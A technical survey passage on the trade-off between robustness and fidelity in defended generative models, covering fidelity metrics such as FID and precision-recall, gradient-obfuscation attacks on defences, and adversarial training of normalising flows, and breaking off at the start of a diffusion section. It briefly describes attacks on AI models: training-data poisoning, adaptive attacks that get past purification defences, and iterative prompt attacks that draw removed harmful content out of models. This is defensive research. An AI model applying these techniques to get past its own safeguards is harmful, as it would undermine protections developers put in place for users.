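# Robustness and fidelity in defended generative models, classical and quantum

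## What generative models learn, how they are attacked, and how the cost of a defence is measured

A generative model is a program that learns a probability distribution from examples and can then draw new samples from it. Image generators and chatbots work this way, and researchers have built small generative models for quantum computers. An attacker can target any of these models by changing an input slightly so that the output goes badly wrong, planting false examples in the training data, extracting private records from the finished model, or getting it to produce material that its developer tried to remove. Developers have defences against each of these attacks, but a defence often changes the distribution that the model learns. It may widen or blur the distribution, make rare samples even rarer, or remove part of the distribution entirely.

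Robustness is how little an attacker with specified capabilities can change in a model or extract from it. Fidelity is how closely the model's distribution matches the data, in both the quality of individual samples and the coverage of rare cases. Improving one often worsens the other, but how large this trade-off appears depends heavily on how experimenters measure both.

### Learning a distribution

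A generative model is trained on a finite sample from an unknown distribution, P, and learns a second distribution, Q, that should resemble P. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) point out in *Generative Models for Security* that learning Q is an underspecified problem, because countless distributions are compatible with any one training set. For example, a Q that only reproduces the training images fits them perfectly but generates nothing new. Each family of models deals with this by building in assumptions, and those assumptions largely determine which mistakes the family tends to make.

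A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an example x into a probability distribution over short vectors of latent variables z, and the decoder turns a vector drawn from that distribution back into an example. Training pushes the reconstructions towards the originals and the encoder's distributions towards a fixed Gaussian, so that decoding a random draw from that Gaussian gives a new sample. Images generated by VAEs tend to be blurry.

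In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise into samples, and a discriminator learns to distinguish those samples from real data. The two networks train against each other. A GAN never computes the probability of an example. Its training can also lead to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of convincing output and leaves out the rest of the data's variety.

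A normalising flow is an invertible network f that maps data to Gaussian noise. Because the map is invertible, the model has an exact density:

log Q(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|

Here p_Z is the Gaussian density and J_f(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, so the last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Running f backwards on random noise produces samples.

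Diffusion models start from a training example and add a little Gaussian noise at each of many steps until only noise is left. A network learns to predict the noise by minimising the squared error of its prediction. To generate, the model starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. An autoregressive language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and multiplies conditional probabilities, Q(x) = Q(x₁) · Q(x₂ | x₁) · Q(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, so it generates text one token at a time. Quantum generative models hold the distribution in a quantum state, and measuring the state yields a sample.

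### Four threats

Any statement about robustness needs a threat model, an account of what the attacker controls and wants. Four of them matter here.

An attacker who controls a single input can replace x with a nearby x′. The perturbation budget ε limits the change, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice for images, caps the change to any one pixel value, while ℓ₂ caps the overall length of the change. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) describe the attack on a VAE in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*. The attacker searches within the budget for the x′ whose reconstruction is farthest from that of x, or whose latent code is farthest from the original code. An attacker can also alter a generator's random input. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) optimised changes to the latent codes of StyleGANv2,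 a GAN that draws faces, in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, and the resulting faces had conspicuous artefacts.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker controls a contamination fraction η of the training set and wants the model to learn something other than P. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) describes a diffusion model trained on handwritten digits after its developers had replaced a share of the images with adversarially altered versions. When they replaced the whole set, the model generated new attack images that were about as far from the clean digits, measured class by class, as the altered images were.

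Other attackers try to extract information about the training data from the finished model. They query the model or inspect its weights to reconstruct a training example or to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Rare records are the hardest to handle because they are the most exposed when a model reproduces them faithfully. Differential privacy, the standard defence, adds noise during training to bound the influence of any single record.

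Finally, an attacker who controls only the prompt may try to draw out content that the developer has removed from the model, such as a living artist's style or instructions for making a weapon. Removal deliberately moves the model away from P, so the relevant loss of fidelity is the damage to everything the developer meant to keep.

### Measures of fidelity

The obvious score for a model that assigns a probability Q(x) to every example x is the log-likelihood of data held back from training. For images, researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, −log₂ Q(x) / d, where d is the number of values in x (3,072 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image). Lower is better. A model that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely scores exactly 8.

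The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the two distributions directly:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x))

The average negative log-likelihood equals this divergence plus the entropy of P. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so raising the likelihood lowers the divergence. The divergence grows without limit as Q(x) approaches zero for any x that occurs in the data. For this reason, *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) argues that maximum-likelihood training effectively prevents a model from dropping a mode (a region where the distribution concentrates probability, such as one kind of image), whereas GAN training allows it.

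A VAE cannot compute log Q(x), which would require a sum over every possible latent code. Its developers settle for the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

log Q(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z))

The expectation is over codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x), so the first term measures reconstruction, and the second penalizes codes that stray from the Gaussian p(z). A fall in a defended VAE's ELBO can come from a worse model or just from a looser bound.

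Theorists often prefer the total variation distance, TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Estimating it from samples of images is infeasible without first simplifying the images.

Likelihood has another drawback, which Bauer and Bindschaedler also note: it matches human judgement poorly. Background colour can move it a great deal, and a sharp, realistic picture may have a lower likelihood than a murky one. Image researchers therefore lean on the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). They pass real and generated images through Inception, a network that classifies photographs, take the features from one of its last layers, fit a Gaussian to each set of features, and compute

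FID = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^½)

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the features. Lower is better. A stable estimate takes a lot of images, usually 10,000 or 50,000 according to *MIND* (2026), a paper that proposes a replacement.

FID compresses every kind of error into one number. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, split the error in two. In their definition, Q has precision α at recall β if some shared distribution M allows the decomposition

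P = βM + (1 − β)N_P and Q = αM + (1 − α)N_Q

N_P is the part of the data that the model misses, and N_Q is the part of the model's output with no counterpart in the data. Different choices of M give different pairs of precision and recall, which trace a curve. Precision and recall are both 1 − TV(P, Q) at the point where they are equal.

### How a rare mode goes missing

Suppose a set of animal photographs is 98% dogs and 2% foxes, and Model A draws perfect dogs but never a fox. Its precision is 1, since every picture could have come from the data, and its recall is 0.98. Its total variation distance from the data is only 0.02. Someone who looks through the samples will find nothing wrong with them.

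Likelihood does better in principle, because KL(P‖Q) is infinite when the model Q gives zero probability to images that occur under the data distribution P. But if Model A gives foxes a total probability of one in a million and is otherwise perfect, the divergence is only about 0.26 bits per image. Spread over 3,072 dimensions, that is less than 0.0001 bits per dimension, far smaller than the two decimal places that papers commonly report can show.

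FID can favour a model that leaves out a rare class. In a simplified example, the network reduces each photograph to one number, with dogs scattered around 0 and foxes around 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Model A produces no foxes and gets an FID of 0.059. Model B produces dogs and foxes in the right proportions, but every feature value is too high by 0.25, and it gets a worse FID of 0.0625. Someone choosing by FID would pick the model without foxes, which could be a serious mistake if the rare class were a type of tumour in a collection of scans.

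Sajjadi and colleagues compared two GANs with similar FIDs, 32 and 29, both trained on handwritten digits. One produced realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other appeared to produce all ten, but poorly. Precision-recall curves distinguished the two models.

Recall also has limits. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced the version most people now use, which checks whether each real image falls in a region that the generated images occupy, and the reverse for precision. On an artificial data set with five modes, it worked as it should. When modes were missing, precision stayed perfect and recall equalled the fraction of modes covered. But recall can miss a mode that shrinks without vanishing. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) reports an experiment on digits in which standard precision and recall did not change until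 the dropped digits had disappeared entirely, because both measures test only whether a region has any probability, not how much. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures with simple checks on artificial data, several of them about dropped or invented modes, and every measure failed many. Precision and recall are still worth reporting next to FID, but high recall is weak evidence that a defence has preserved the rare cases.

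### Manipulating FID, and a more robust version

One of two weaknesses that make FID open to manipulation is statistical. FID depends only on means and covariances, and practically any distribution shares its mean and covariance with a different one. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from noise and optimised 512 images only to match the feature mean and covariance of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images still looked like noise but scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 real photographs held back from the reference set. With so few images, sampling error alone pushes FID up.

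The other weakness is the Inception network. Like those of most image classifiers, its outputs can change greatly in response to small, well-chosen changes to an image. Alfarra and colleagues changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the changes to move each image's features as far as possible from their original values. The changes were invisible, yet the FID between the original and altered sets was 7,929. They also optimised random noise until its features matched those of real photographs, and reached an FID of 1.05.

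FID can be misleadingly low even without an attacker. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, used FID directly as a training loss and reached 0.72 on ImageNet. This is lower than the 1.68 scored by real validation photographs, although people can still tell the generated images from real ones. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, continued this kind of training and found that between 50,000 and 75,000 steps the Inception-based distance fell by 29.4%, while the same distance computed with features from another network, CLIP, rose by 8.5%. They also learned a single noise pattern that added visible artefacts to every image yet lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56. A defence tuned to keep FID low can therefore reduce image quality more than its FID indicates.

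Alfarra and colleagues propose R-FID as a remedy, which keeps the formula but replaces the network with an adversarially trained Inception. Adversarial training uses inputs altered to make the loss as large as a budget allows. They call this budget κ and try two values.

| Attack on real ImageNet photographs | FID | R-FID, κ = 64 | R-FID, κ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shifts up to 0.01 | 7,929 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
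| Pixel shifts up to 0.03 | – | 657.9 | 264.6 |

That is a very large improvement, and R-FID still responds to ordinary damage. It rose from 16.65 to 198.3 as the researchers added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the photographs. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) similarly found that adversarially trained versions of CLIP and DINO, another image encoder, agreed better with human judgements of similarity than the ordinary versions did, on both clean and attacked images.

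Some of the other claims for R-FID are less convincing. StyleGANv2 gets an FID of 2.65 and an R-FID of 113.8 against real faces, and Alfarra and colleagues conclude that its output is much farther from reality than its FID implies. But Yang and colleagues warn that raw Fréchet distances are not comparable between networks. A better argument is that the R-FID between two sets of StyleGANv2 faces made at different settings is only 9.9, so the gap to real faces is large on R-FID's own scale. Alfarra and colleagues also fault FID for ranking ordinary StyleGANv2 output (2.65) above "truncated" output (21.81), which comes from the middle of the latent space and has fewer artefacts. But truncation reduces variety, and a distance between distributions should increase when variety falls. R-FID also ranks the ordinary output higher. Changing the network also leaves FID's statistical weakness in place,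 since R-FID still compares only means and covariances.

### Drawing a trade-off curve

Most defences have a setting that makes them stronger or weaker, such as the budget in adversarial training or the amount of noise in private training. To draw a trade-off curve, an experimenter trains the model at several values of that setting and measures each version's robustness under attack and its fidelity with no attack. Each version gives one point on the curve, with the undefended model at one end.

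The curve matters because a single point is ambiguous. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* makes this argument about precision and recall. A rise in precision may be a movement along the curve, which lowers recall, or a shift of the whole curve, which is real progress. Similarly, if defence X has better fidelity but worse robustness than defence Y, X may be no better than Y at a weaker setting. Only a comparison at equal robustness can show whether it is.

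The choice of fidelity measure can make the plot misleading. Chen varied the guidance setting, which controls how strongly the image follows the requested class, in two diffusion-type models. The samples scattered too widely at low guidance, and bunched together and lost variety at high guidance. FID could not distinguish these errors because it has no sign and stays the same when the real and generated sets are swapped. A defence that widens the distribution and one that erases its edges can therefore appear at the same point on a plot that uses FID as its fidelity axis. Precision and recall help to separate them, as does the signed measure of spread that Chen proposes. FID is also biased. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) recalls earlier work showing that its sampling error depends on the model under test, so using equal sample sizes does not make small differences trustworthy.

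### When a robustness figure counts

The other axis, robustness, is easier to get wrong because each figure comes from a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on poisoned document collections, repeats the now-standard rule that tests must include an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and optimises against it, and that tests using only attacks older than the defence do not establish robustness.

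The rule is so strict because a defence can make the model's gradient useless to an attacker while leaving the model as fragile as before. Most attacks on inputs follow the gradient of the model's loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can disrupt this gradient. A non-differentiable step, such as rounding, leaves no gradient or a wrong one. Randomness gives a different gradient on every run. Long chains of computation make the gradient vanish or explode.

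Attackers can counter each way of hiding gradients. If a defence includes a non-differentiable step, the attacker runs it normally in the forward direction and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, a method called BPDA. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A change of variables can avoid a long chain of computation. Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from a single conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and of those, six failed completely and one failed in part. Adversarial training did not rely on hidden gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at a budget of 0.031.

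The same paper lists warning signs of hidden gradients:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the model do better than attacks with it;
- an unlimited budget still does not bring complete success;
- random search finds damaging inputs where gradient search fails;
- a larger budget does not help the attacker.

Researchers began using the list as a pass-or-fail test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the list does not cover every case, especially for defences that inject noise, so a defence can show none of the signs and still get its score from hidden gradients.

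In diffusion purification, the defender adds noise to an incoming image and uses a diffusion model to clean it before passing it to a classifier. Computing an exact gradient through all the cleaning steps used to need too much memory, so testers used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, made the exact gradient practical to compute by storing the intermediate images and recomputing each step during the backward pass. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, one such defence had a published accuracy of 70.64% under attack, but Du and colleagues reduced it to 42.75%. They had measured about 86% on the same images with BPDA, the technique that had exposed the defences of 2018. Another purifier, built on an energy-based model (a generative model that scores how plausible an image is),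 fell from 49.8% under BPDA to 6.08% with exact gradients.

Some evaluations also overstate an attack's success. Purification is random, so counting an attack as successful the first time the classifier makes a mistake inflates the success rate by chance. Du and colleagues rechecked an earlier attack by purifying each image fifty times and found the defence stronger than first reported.

Gradients can also vanish unintentionally. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues traced weak attacks on autoencoders to layers whose weight matrices have singular values near zero. These layers almost erase changes in some directions, and they shrink the gradient too. The group's attack maximises the product of the change in the output and the summed changes at the intermediate layers, so a layer without this problem can still give the attack a direction when others do not. It did markedly more damage than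 standard attacks within the same budget, so published robustness figures for ordinary VAEs may well be too high.

Some defences withstand attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) compared neural image compressors as purifiers and found that one, Hyperprior, only masked its gradients and failed once the attackers used substitutes for them. A compressor trained to produce realistic images lost little accuracy under the same attacks. Plain JPEG compression does badly. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tested AI agents on images of web-shop pages, accuracy under attack with JPEG was 40.0% when the attacker was unaware of the compression and 8.3% when the attacker planned for it.

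Fixed tests are also misleading for prompt attacks, which often need no gradients. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) used a standard set of harmful requests to test two fixed defences against two attacks that revise the prompt after every failure, and both defences failed. A developer who removes content from a model and then tests it against a list of known prompts learns little about whether it would resist an attacker who can keep trying.

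## Training flows on worst-case inputs: why the learned distribution widens

Adversarial training began as a defence for classifiers, and it held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked it in 2018. It carries over to normalising flows with little change, because a flow computes an exact density and its developers already train it by minimising the negative log-likelihood. The robust version of that training problem is

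min_θ E_{x∼P} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} −log Q_θ(x + δ) ]

where θ stands for the weights of the flow. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change δ, within the budget ε, that gives the training example x the lowest density. The outer minimum is the developer's problem: adjust the weights until even the altered examples have a fairly high density. In practice the developer alternates, taking a few gradient steps on δ and then one on θ.

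A density must integrate to 1, so a model that raises its density around the data must lower it elsewhere, and much of that reduction has to come at the data points themselves. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2020) analysed this tradeoff for a linear flow, whose learned distribution is a Gaussian.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose the data come from an n-dimensional Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and the model is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in every direction. The loss on an example x is

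−log Q(x) = (n/2) log(2πσ²) + ‖x − μ‖² / (2σ²)

Only the distance from x to the mean matters here. An attacker with an ℓ₂ budget therefore pushes x straight outwards, and the distance grows from ‖x − μ‖ to ‖x − μ‖ + ε. These pushes balance out around the centre, so the robust fit keeps the true mean. Its variance is the average squared distance of the altered points divided by n:

σ² = E(‖x‖ + ε)² / n = 1 + α, with α = (2ε·E‖x‖ + ε²) / n

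With n = 10 and ε = 1, the average distance E‖x‖ is 3.08 and α is about 0.72. The standard deviation rises by 31%, and samples from the robust model lie 4.04 from the centre on average, close to the old distance plus the budget (4.08). Only about 9% of the real data lies at least that far out.

Robust training raises the loss on clean data by (n/2)[log(1 + α) − α/(1 + α)], or about 0.61 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). An attack adds nα/2 = 3.58 nats to the ordinary model's loss but only 2.09 nats to the robust model's. Relative to the ordinary model's loss on clean data, the loss under attack is therefore 3.58 nats higher for the ordinary model and 2.70 nats higher for the robust one.

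The trade-off differs at other values of the budget ε. This table uses the same ε for training and attack, and gives every loss in nats above the ordinary model's loss on clean data.

| Budget ε | Variance of robust model | Robust model, clean data | Ordinary model, attacked | Robust model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.61 | 3.58 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.74 | 8.17 | 4.84 |

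At small budgets, the model loses nearly as much performance on clean data as it gains under attack. As the budget grows, the gain becomes larger relative to the loss, but the loss on clean data also keeps growing.

The robust model fits the data worse by only 0.61 nats, or 0.09 bits per dimension, but its total variation distance from the data is 0.45, meaning that 45% of its probability would have to move to match the data distribution. At the point on the precision-recall curve where precision and recall are equal, both are therefore 0.55.

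The widening also depends on the number of dimensions, n. For an image with 3,072 values and the same ε = 1, α is below 0.04 and the log-likelihood of clean data falls by about 1 nat for the whole image, too little to show in a table of bits per dimension. But image attacks usually have a limit per pixel, so the total length of the change can grow with √n. If ε = c√n, the variance stays near (1 + c)² as n grows, and the drop in clean log-likelihood grows in proportion to n.

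### Repeated rounds and other distributions

Pope and colleagues describe adversarial training as a series of rounds and derive a variance of (1 + α)^m after m rounds. In the example, ten rounds would give a variance of about 220. The formula assumes that each round perturbs points from the distribution fitted in the previous round, with a budget proportional to that distribution's standard deviation. If the budget stays at 1, ten such rounds give a variance of about 17.

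The min-max objective behaves differently because the training data stay fixed. The outward direction doesn't depend on σ², so attacking the widened model produces the same altered points as before. Refitting therefore gives 1.72 again, and further training doesn't widen the Gaussian any more.

*Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation* (Xie, 2026) solves this fixed-data problem for Gaussians with correlated variables and variances that differ between directions. Xie equates the ℓ₂ version with an estimator from *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation* (2018), which guards against every Gaussian within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the one fitted to the data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the example above, the two are close but not identical. A Wasserstein limit applies to the average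 movement, so an attacker can move points that are already far out more than the others, and the variance becomes 1.73 instead of 1.72.

Xie's analysis also shows that the widening stops mattering if the developer shrinks the budget faster than 1/√N as the number N of training examples grows, because the bias it adds then becomes negligible next to ordinary sampling error. If the budget shrinks at that rate or more slowly, a bias remains. A developer who faces a real attacker can't choose the budget this way, so the widening is permanent for a fixed ε.

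Some widening is useful when data are scarce. With fewer examples than dimensions, the ℓ₂ robust problem still has a solution for such a Gaussian, but ordinary maximum likelihood does not, because the likelihood grows without limit as the variance shrinks in directions the data never cover.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, finding the exact worst perturbation is computationally intractable, so Xie minimises an upper bound on the loss. This bound is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the entries of the precision matrix, which describe how each pair of variables depends on each other given the rest. The penalty can push weak entries to exactly zero. This helps when those entries are only noise from a small sample, but if they reflect real dependencies, the model loses them.

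None of this requires the data to be Gaussian. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, reports the best achievable error for estimating an arbitrary smooth density when someone has slightly moved the training points. GPT-5 Pro supplied key steps of the proof. The best estimator is an old one, a kernel density estimator, which places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps up. What changes is the width of the bumps. For N points in p dimensions, a density with smoothness s, and a typical shift of size d (an average of order r), the best width is of the order

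max { N^(−1/(2s+p)), d^(1/(s+1+p/r)) }

The first term is the usual width for clean data. If d is small enough that this term is larger, the shifts don't slow the rate at which the error falls. For larger d, the estimator has to smooth more. In one dimension with s = 2 and r = 2, and ignoring constants, 10,000 points require a width of about 0.16. A shift of 0.001 leaves that unchanged, while a shift of 0.1 raises it to about 0.52. This attacker corrupts the training data instead of the inputs to a finished model, but the remedy is again a wider distribution.

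### One perturbation for every input

So far, the attacker has chosen a separate δ for each input. Adding the same δ to every input takes less computation, but this attack is weak against the Gaussian. The shared shift moves some points away from the mean and others towards it. These effects partly offset each other, so the average loss rises by only ε²/2 = 0.5 nats, whatever the direction of δ.

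Pope and colleagues found that adversarial training fails to defend against an attack that shifts every input by the same δ. The best fit to the shifted training data is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by δ. The variance does not change, so the model is as sensitive as before, and its loss on clean data is now 0.5 nats higher. If the attacker reverses the shift, the data are centred two units from the model's mean and the loss rises by 2 nats, four times the increase from the original attack. The next round of training then moves the mean to the other side.

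Solving the min-max problem exactly, instead of alternating, would avoid this swinging. The exact solution keeps the true mean and sets the variance to 1 + ε²/n = 1.1. But even this optimum only lowers the damage from 0.50 to 0.48 nats.

Adversarial training affects classifiers differently from flows. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes ordinary adversarial training as surprisingly effective against shared perturbations, and reports that a version designed for them reaches high robustness with a smaller loss of accuracy. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) also trains robust classifiers, by updating one shared perturbation alongside the weights. The difference probably arises because a classifier can learn to ignore a pattern unrelated to the label, whereas a density model has to assign a probability to the whole image, including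 the pattern.

### Attacks on GLOW and RealNVP

Pope and colleagues also attacked two deep flows, RealNVP and its successor GLOW. They altered images from the data distribution to lower their likelihood, and images from outside it to raise theirs. Both flows were extremely sensitive to both attacks.

They then defended GLOW in two ways. One was adversarial training as above. The other, hybrid training, used clean and attacked images in equal numbers. RealNVP was only a target, so the evidence for the defence comes from a single architecture. These are the results for CIFAR-10 in bits per dimension, with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness:

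| Training of GLOW | Clean images | Attacked images, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.4 | 2.0 million |
| Adversarial | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Hybrid, 1:1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

A score of 2.0 million is far worse than the 8 that uniform guessing gets. GLOW scores an image by mapping it to a latent vector and taking the Gaussian density there. A score this bad means that a typical entry of the vector lies around 1,700 standard deviations from zero. The determinant term in the likelihood makes little difference, because it grows only with the logarithm of the stretching. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an alteration of at most 0.03 per pixel must have grown by a factor of more than 50,000. Scores on CIFAR-10 are unstable at budgets of 8 and above, so the exact figure means little, but the normally trained model has clearly failed.

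The Gaussian example has no such stretching, which is why it predicts the direction of the trade-off much better than its size. GLOW gains far more robustness from adversarial training than a Gaussian does, but it also loses more likelihood on clean images. The loss is 1.3 bits per dimension, or about 4,000 bits per image. For a Gaussian to lose this much through uniform widening alone, its standard deviation would have to be about four times too large in every direction. Uneven widening is more plausible, because natural images vary a lot in overall brightness and colour but very little in fine detail, and a perturbation of 8 levels is large compared with that fine variation.

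Widening also affects the attack that raises the likelihood of images from outside the training distribution. In the ten-dimensional example, the robust model gives a higher density than the ordinary one to every point more than 3.6 from the centre. Moving such a point inwards gains the attacker less than it would under the ordinary model, but the point starts with a higher likelihood. Flows already often give high likelihoods to such images even when nobody has altered them, a problem that *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tries to correct.

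### How much of the cost hybrid training avoids

Compared with purely adversarial training, hybrid training improves the clean score from 4.7 to 3.6, while the attacked score worsens only from 5.8 to 5.9. Since robustness is nearly equal, hybrid training is a real improvement, and about 85% of the harm that adversarial training did to the clean score was avoidable. A stronger attack could change this comparison, and only certified bounds, which exist for some autoencoders, could rule that out.

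The remaining 0.2 bits per dimension may be avoidable too. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, discuss a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from an excellent model and 99% from white noise. The mixture's density is at least a hundredth of that model's everywhere, so its log-likelihood is at most log 100 ≈ 4.61 nats lower, which is tiny compared with the differences of thousands of nats between image models.

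The same inequality applies to robustness. Suppose a developer keeps both the normal and the adversarially trained GLOW and tosses a coin to decide which one generates each image. The density of this mixture, ½Q₁ + ½Q₂, is at least half of either model's density at every point, including any point an attacker might pick. Its loss is therefore at most 1 bit per image above the normal model's on clean data, and at most 1 bit above the robust model's worst case under attack. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so 1 bit per image is about 0.0003 bits per dimension. The mixture would score about 3.4 bits per dimension on clean images and keep essentially all of the robust model's resistance.

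If the mixture is weighted 99 to 1 in favour of the normal model, 99 samples in 100 come from that model, and the guarantee under attack loosens to 6.6 bits per image, or only 0.002 bits per dimension. For images, developers can therefore avoid almost all of the conflict between clean likelihood and likelihood under attack if they accept a mixture in place of a single invertible network. The 0.2 bits that hybrid training still loses probably reflect how hard it is for one network to fit both kinds of image. This argument does not help in ten dimensions, because 1 bit is 0.69 nats and the loss to be avoided was only 0.61 nats.

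Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, also train on clean and attacked images together, using an energy-based model that both classifies and generates. The energy of an image is its negative log-density up to a constant. The attack searches for nearby images with high energy, and training narrows the gap between their energy and that of the clean originals, so perturbed images become more probable, much as in the Gaussian case. On CIFAR-10 the average gap was 5.93 for an earlier model of this type and 0.89 for theirs. Their model classified 68.76% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which is 10.78 points above the best previous adversarial training. Clean accuracy stayed close to its original level, and they call the generated images competitive with those of other joint energy-based models. However, accuracy under AutoAttack does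 not measure how far an attacker can still move the likelihood.

### Likelihood and the quality of samples

The GLOW results measure only likelihood. The 99% noise mixture would have an excellent likelihood, even though almost all its samples would be noise. Theis and colleagues also give the opposite case, in which a model that stores training images and adds invisible noise produces fine samples but has a very poor likelihood. A clean score of 3.6 therefore doesn't show whether hybrid GLOW generates better images than adversarially trained GLOW.

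In one experiment, Pope and colleagues used the normally trained GLOW model to score images generated by the robust model, and the scores resembled those of attacked images. This is consistent with the robust model's samples lying outside the original distribution. But the normally trained model's scores shift so much with tiny changes to an image that they are a poor guide to whether a person would notice anything wrong.

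More recent results conflict on whether better likelihood goes with better samples. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FIDs. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse for TarFlow, a flow built from transformer blocks, whose variants with lower training loss had lower FIDs. Likelihood seems to be a fair guide between similar models trained in the same way, but it may not be one between a normally trained flow and an adversarially trained one.

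TarFlow also suggests how a developer might widen a distribution and still get good samples. A TarFlow model trained with the usual tiny uniform noise, which only fills the gaps between brightness levels, reached 2.99 bits per dimension on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images, compared with 3.81 for GLOW. But when Zhai and colleagues tried to generate images from a model trained with such noise, they had constant numerical problems and got no sensible output. They suspect that the narrow noise forces the flow to learn an ill-conditioned map, one that stretches some directions far more than others. Extreme stretching also made GLOW so easy to attack.

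For generation, the added Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, or about 6 brightness levels, which is close to the attack budget used on GLOW. Random noise widens a distribution much less than a worst-case change of the same length, because in many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the outward direction. In the ten-dimensional Gaussian, noise of length 1 raises the variance to 1.1, while the attack raises it to 1.72.

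A flow trained this way generates noisy images, which Zhai and colleagues clean with the gradient of the model's own log-density:

x = y + σ²∇ log Q(y)

Here y is the noisy sample and σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. If Q matches the noisy data exactly, the result is the average of all the clean images that could have produced y. The smallest amount of noise gave the best FID before this step, but a moderate amount gave the best FID after it. The best TarFlow scored an FID of 2.66 on 64 by 64 ImageNet, within the 1.55 to 2.92 range of the diffusion models in the same comparison.

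Denoising can recover only so much detail, because it averages many possible images and the average is blurry. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a "noise dilemma" in which more training noise improves an image's overall structure but blurs its texture and detail. They train one flow across a range of noise levels, generate at the highest, and remove the noise gradually. Five denoising steps are enough for images that look good, and ten give the best FID.

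In this arrangement the density stays wide and only the samples become sharp. Dividing every sample from the robust Gaussian by 1.31 would likewise restore the data distribution exactly. A defended flow could perhaps keep its robust likelihood and have its samples corrected afterwards. However, the noise in TarFlow is random, and Zhai and colleagues chose it for image quality, so it may offer little protection against an attacker who searches for the worst direction.

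## Training diffusion models on perturbed inputs: when robustness improves fidelity

Adversarial training made flows more robust, but it widened their distribution and worsened their likelihood on clean data. Similar training can instead improve the fidelity of a diffusion model, because the model makes errors while it generates, and training on perturbed inputs can teach it to correct them.

### How sampling departs from training

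To train a diffusion model, a developer takes a clean image x₀, picks a random step t between 1 and T (often 1,000), and mixes the image with Gaussian noise u:

x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · u

The number a_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so x_T is practically pure noise. The network u_θ predicts the noise u from x_t and t, and its loss is the squared error ‖u_θ(x_t, t) − u‖².

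Sampling runs in the opposite direction, and each step's output becomes the next step's input. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step.

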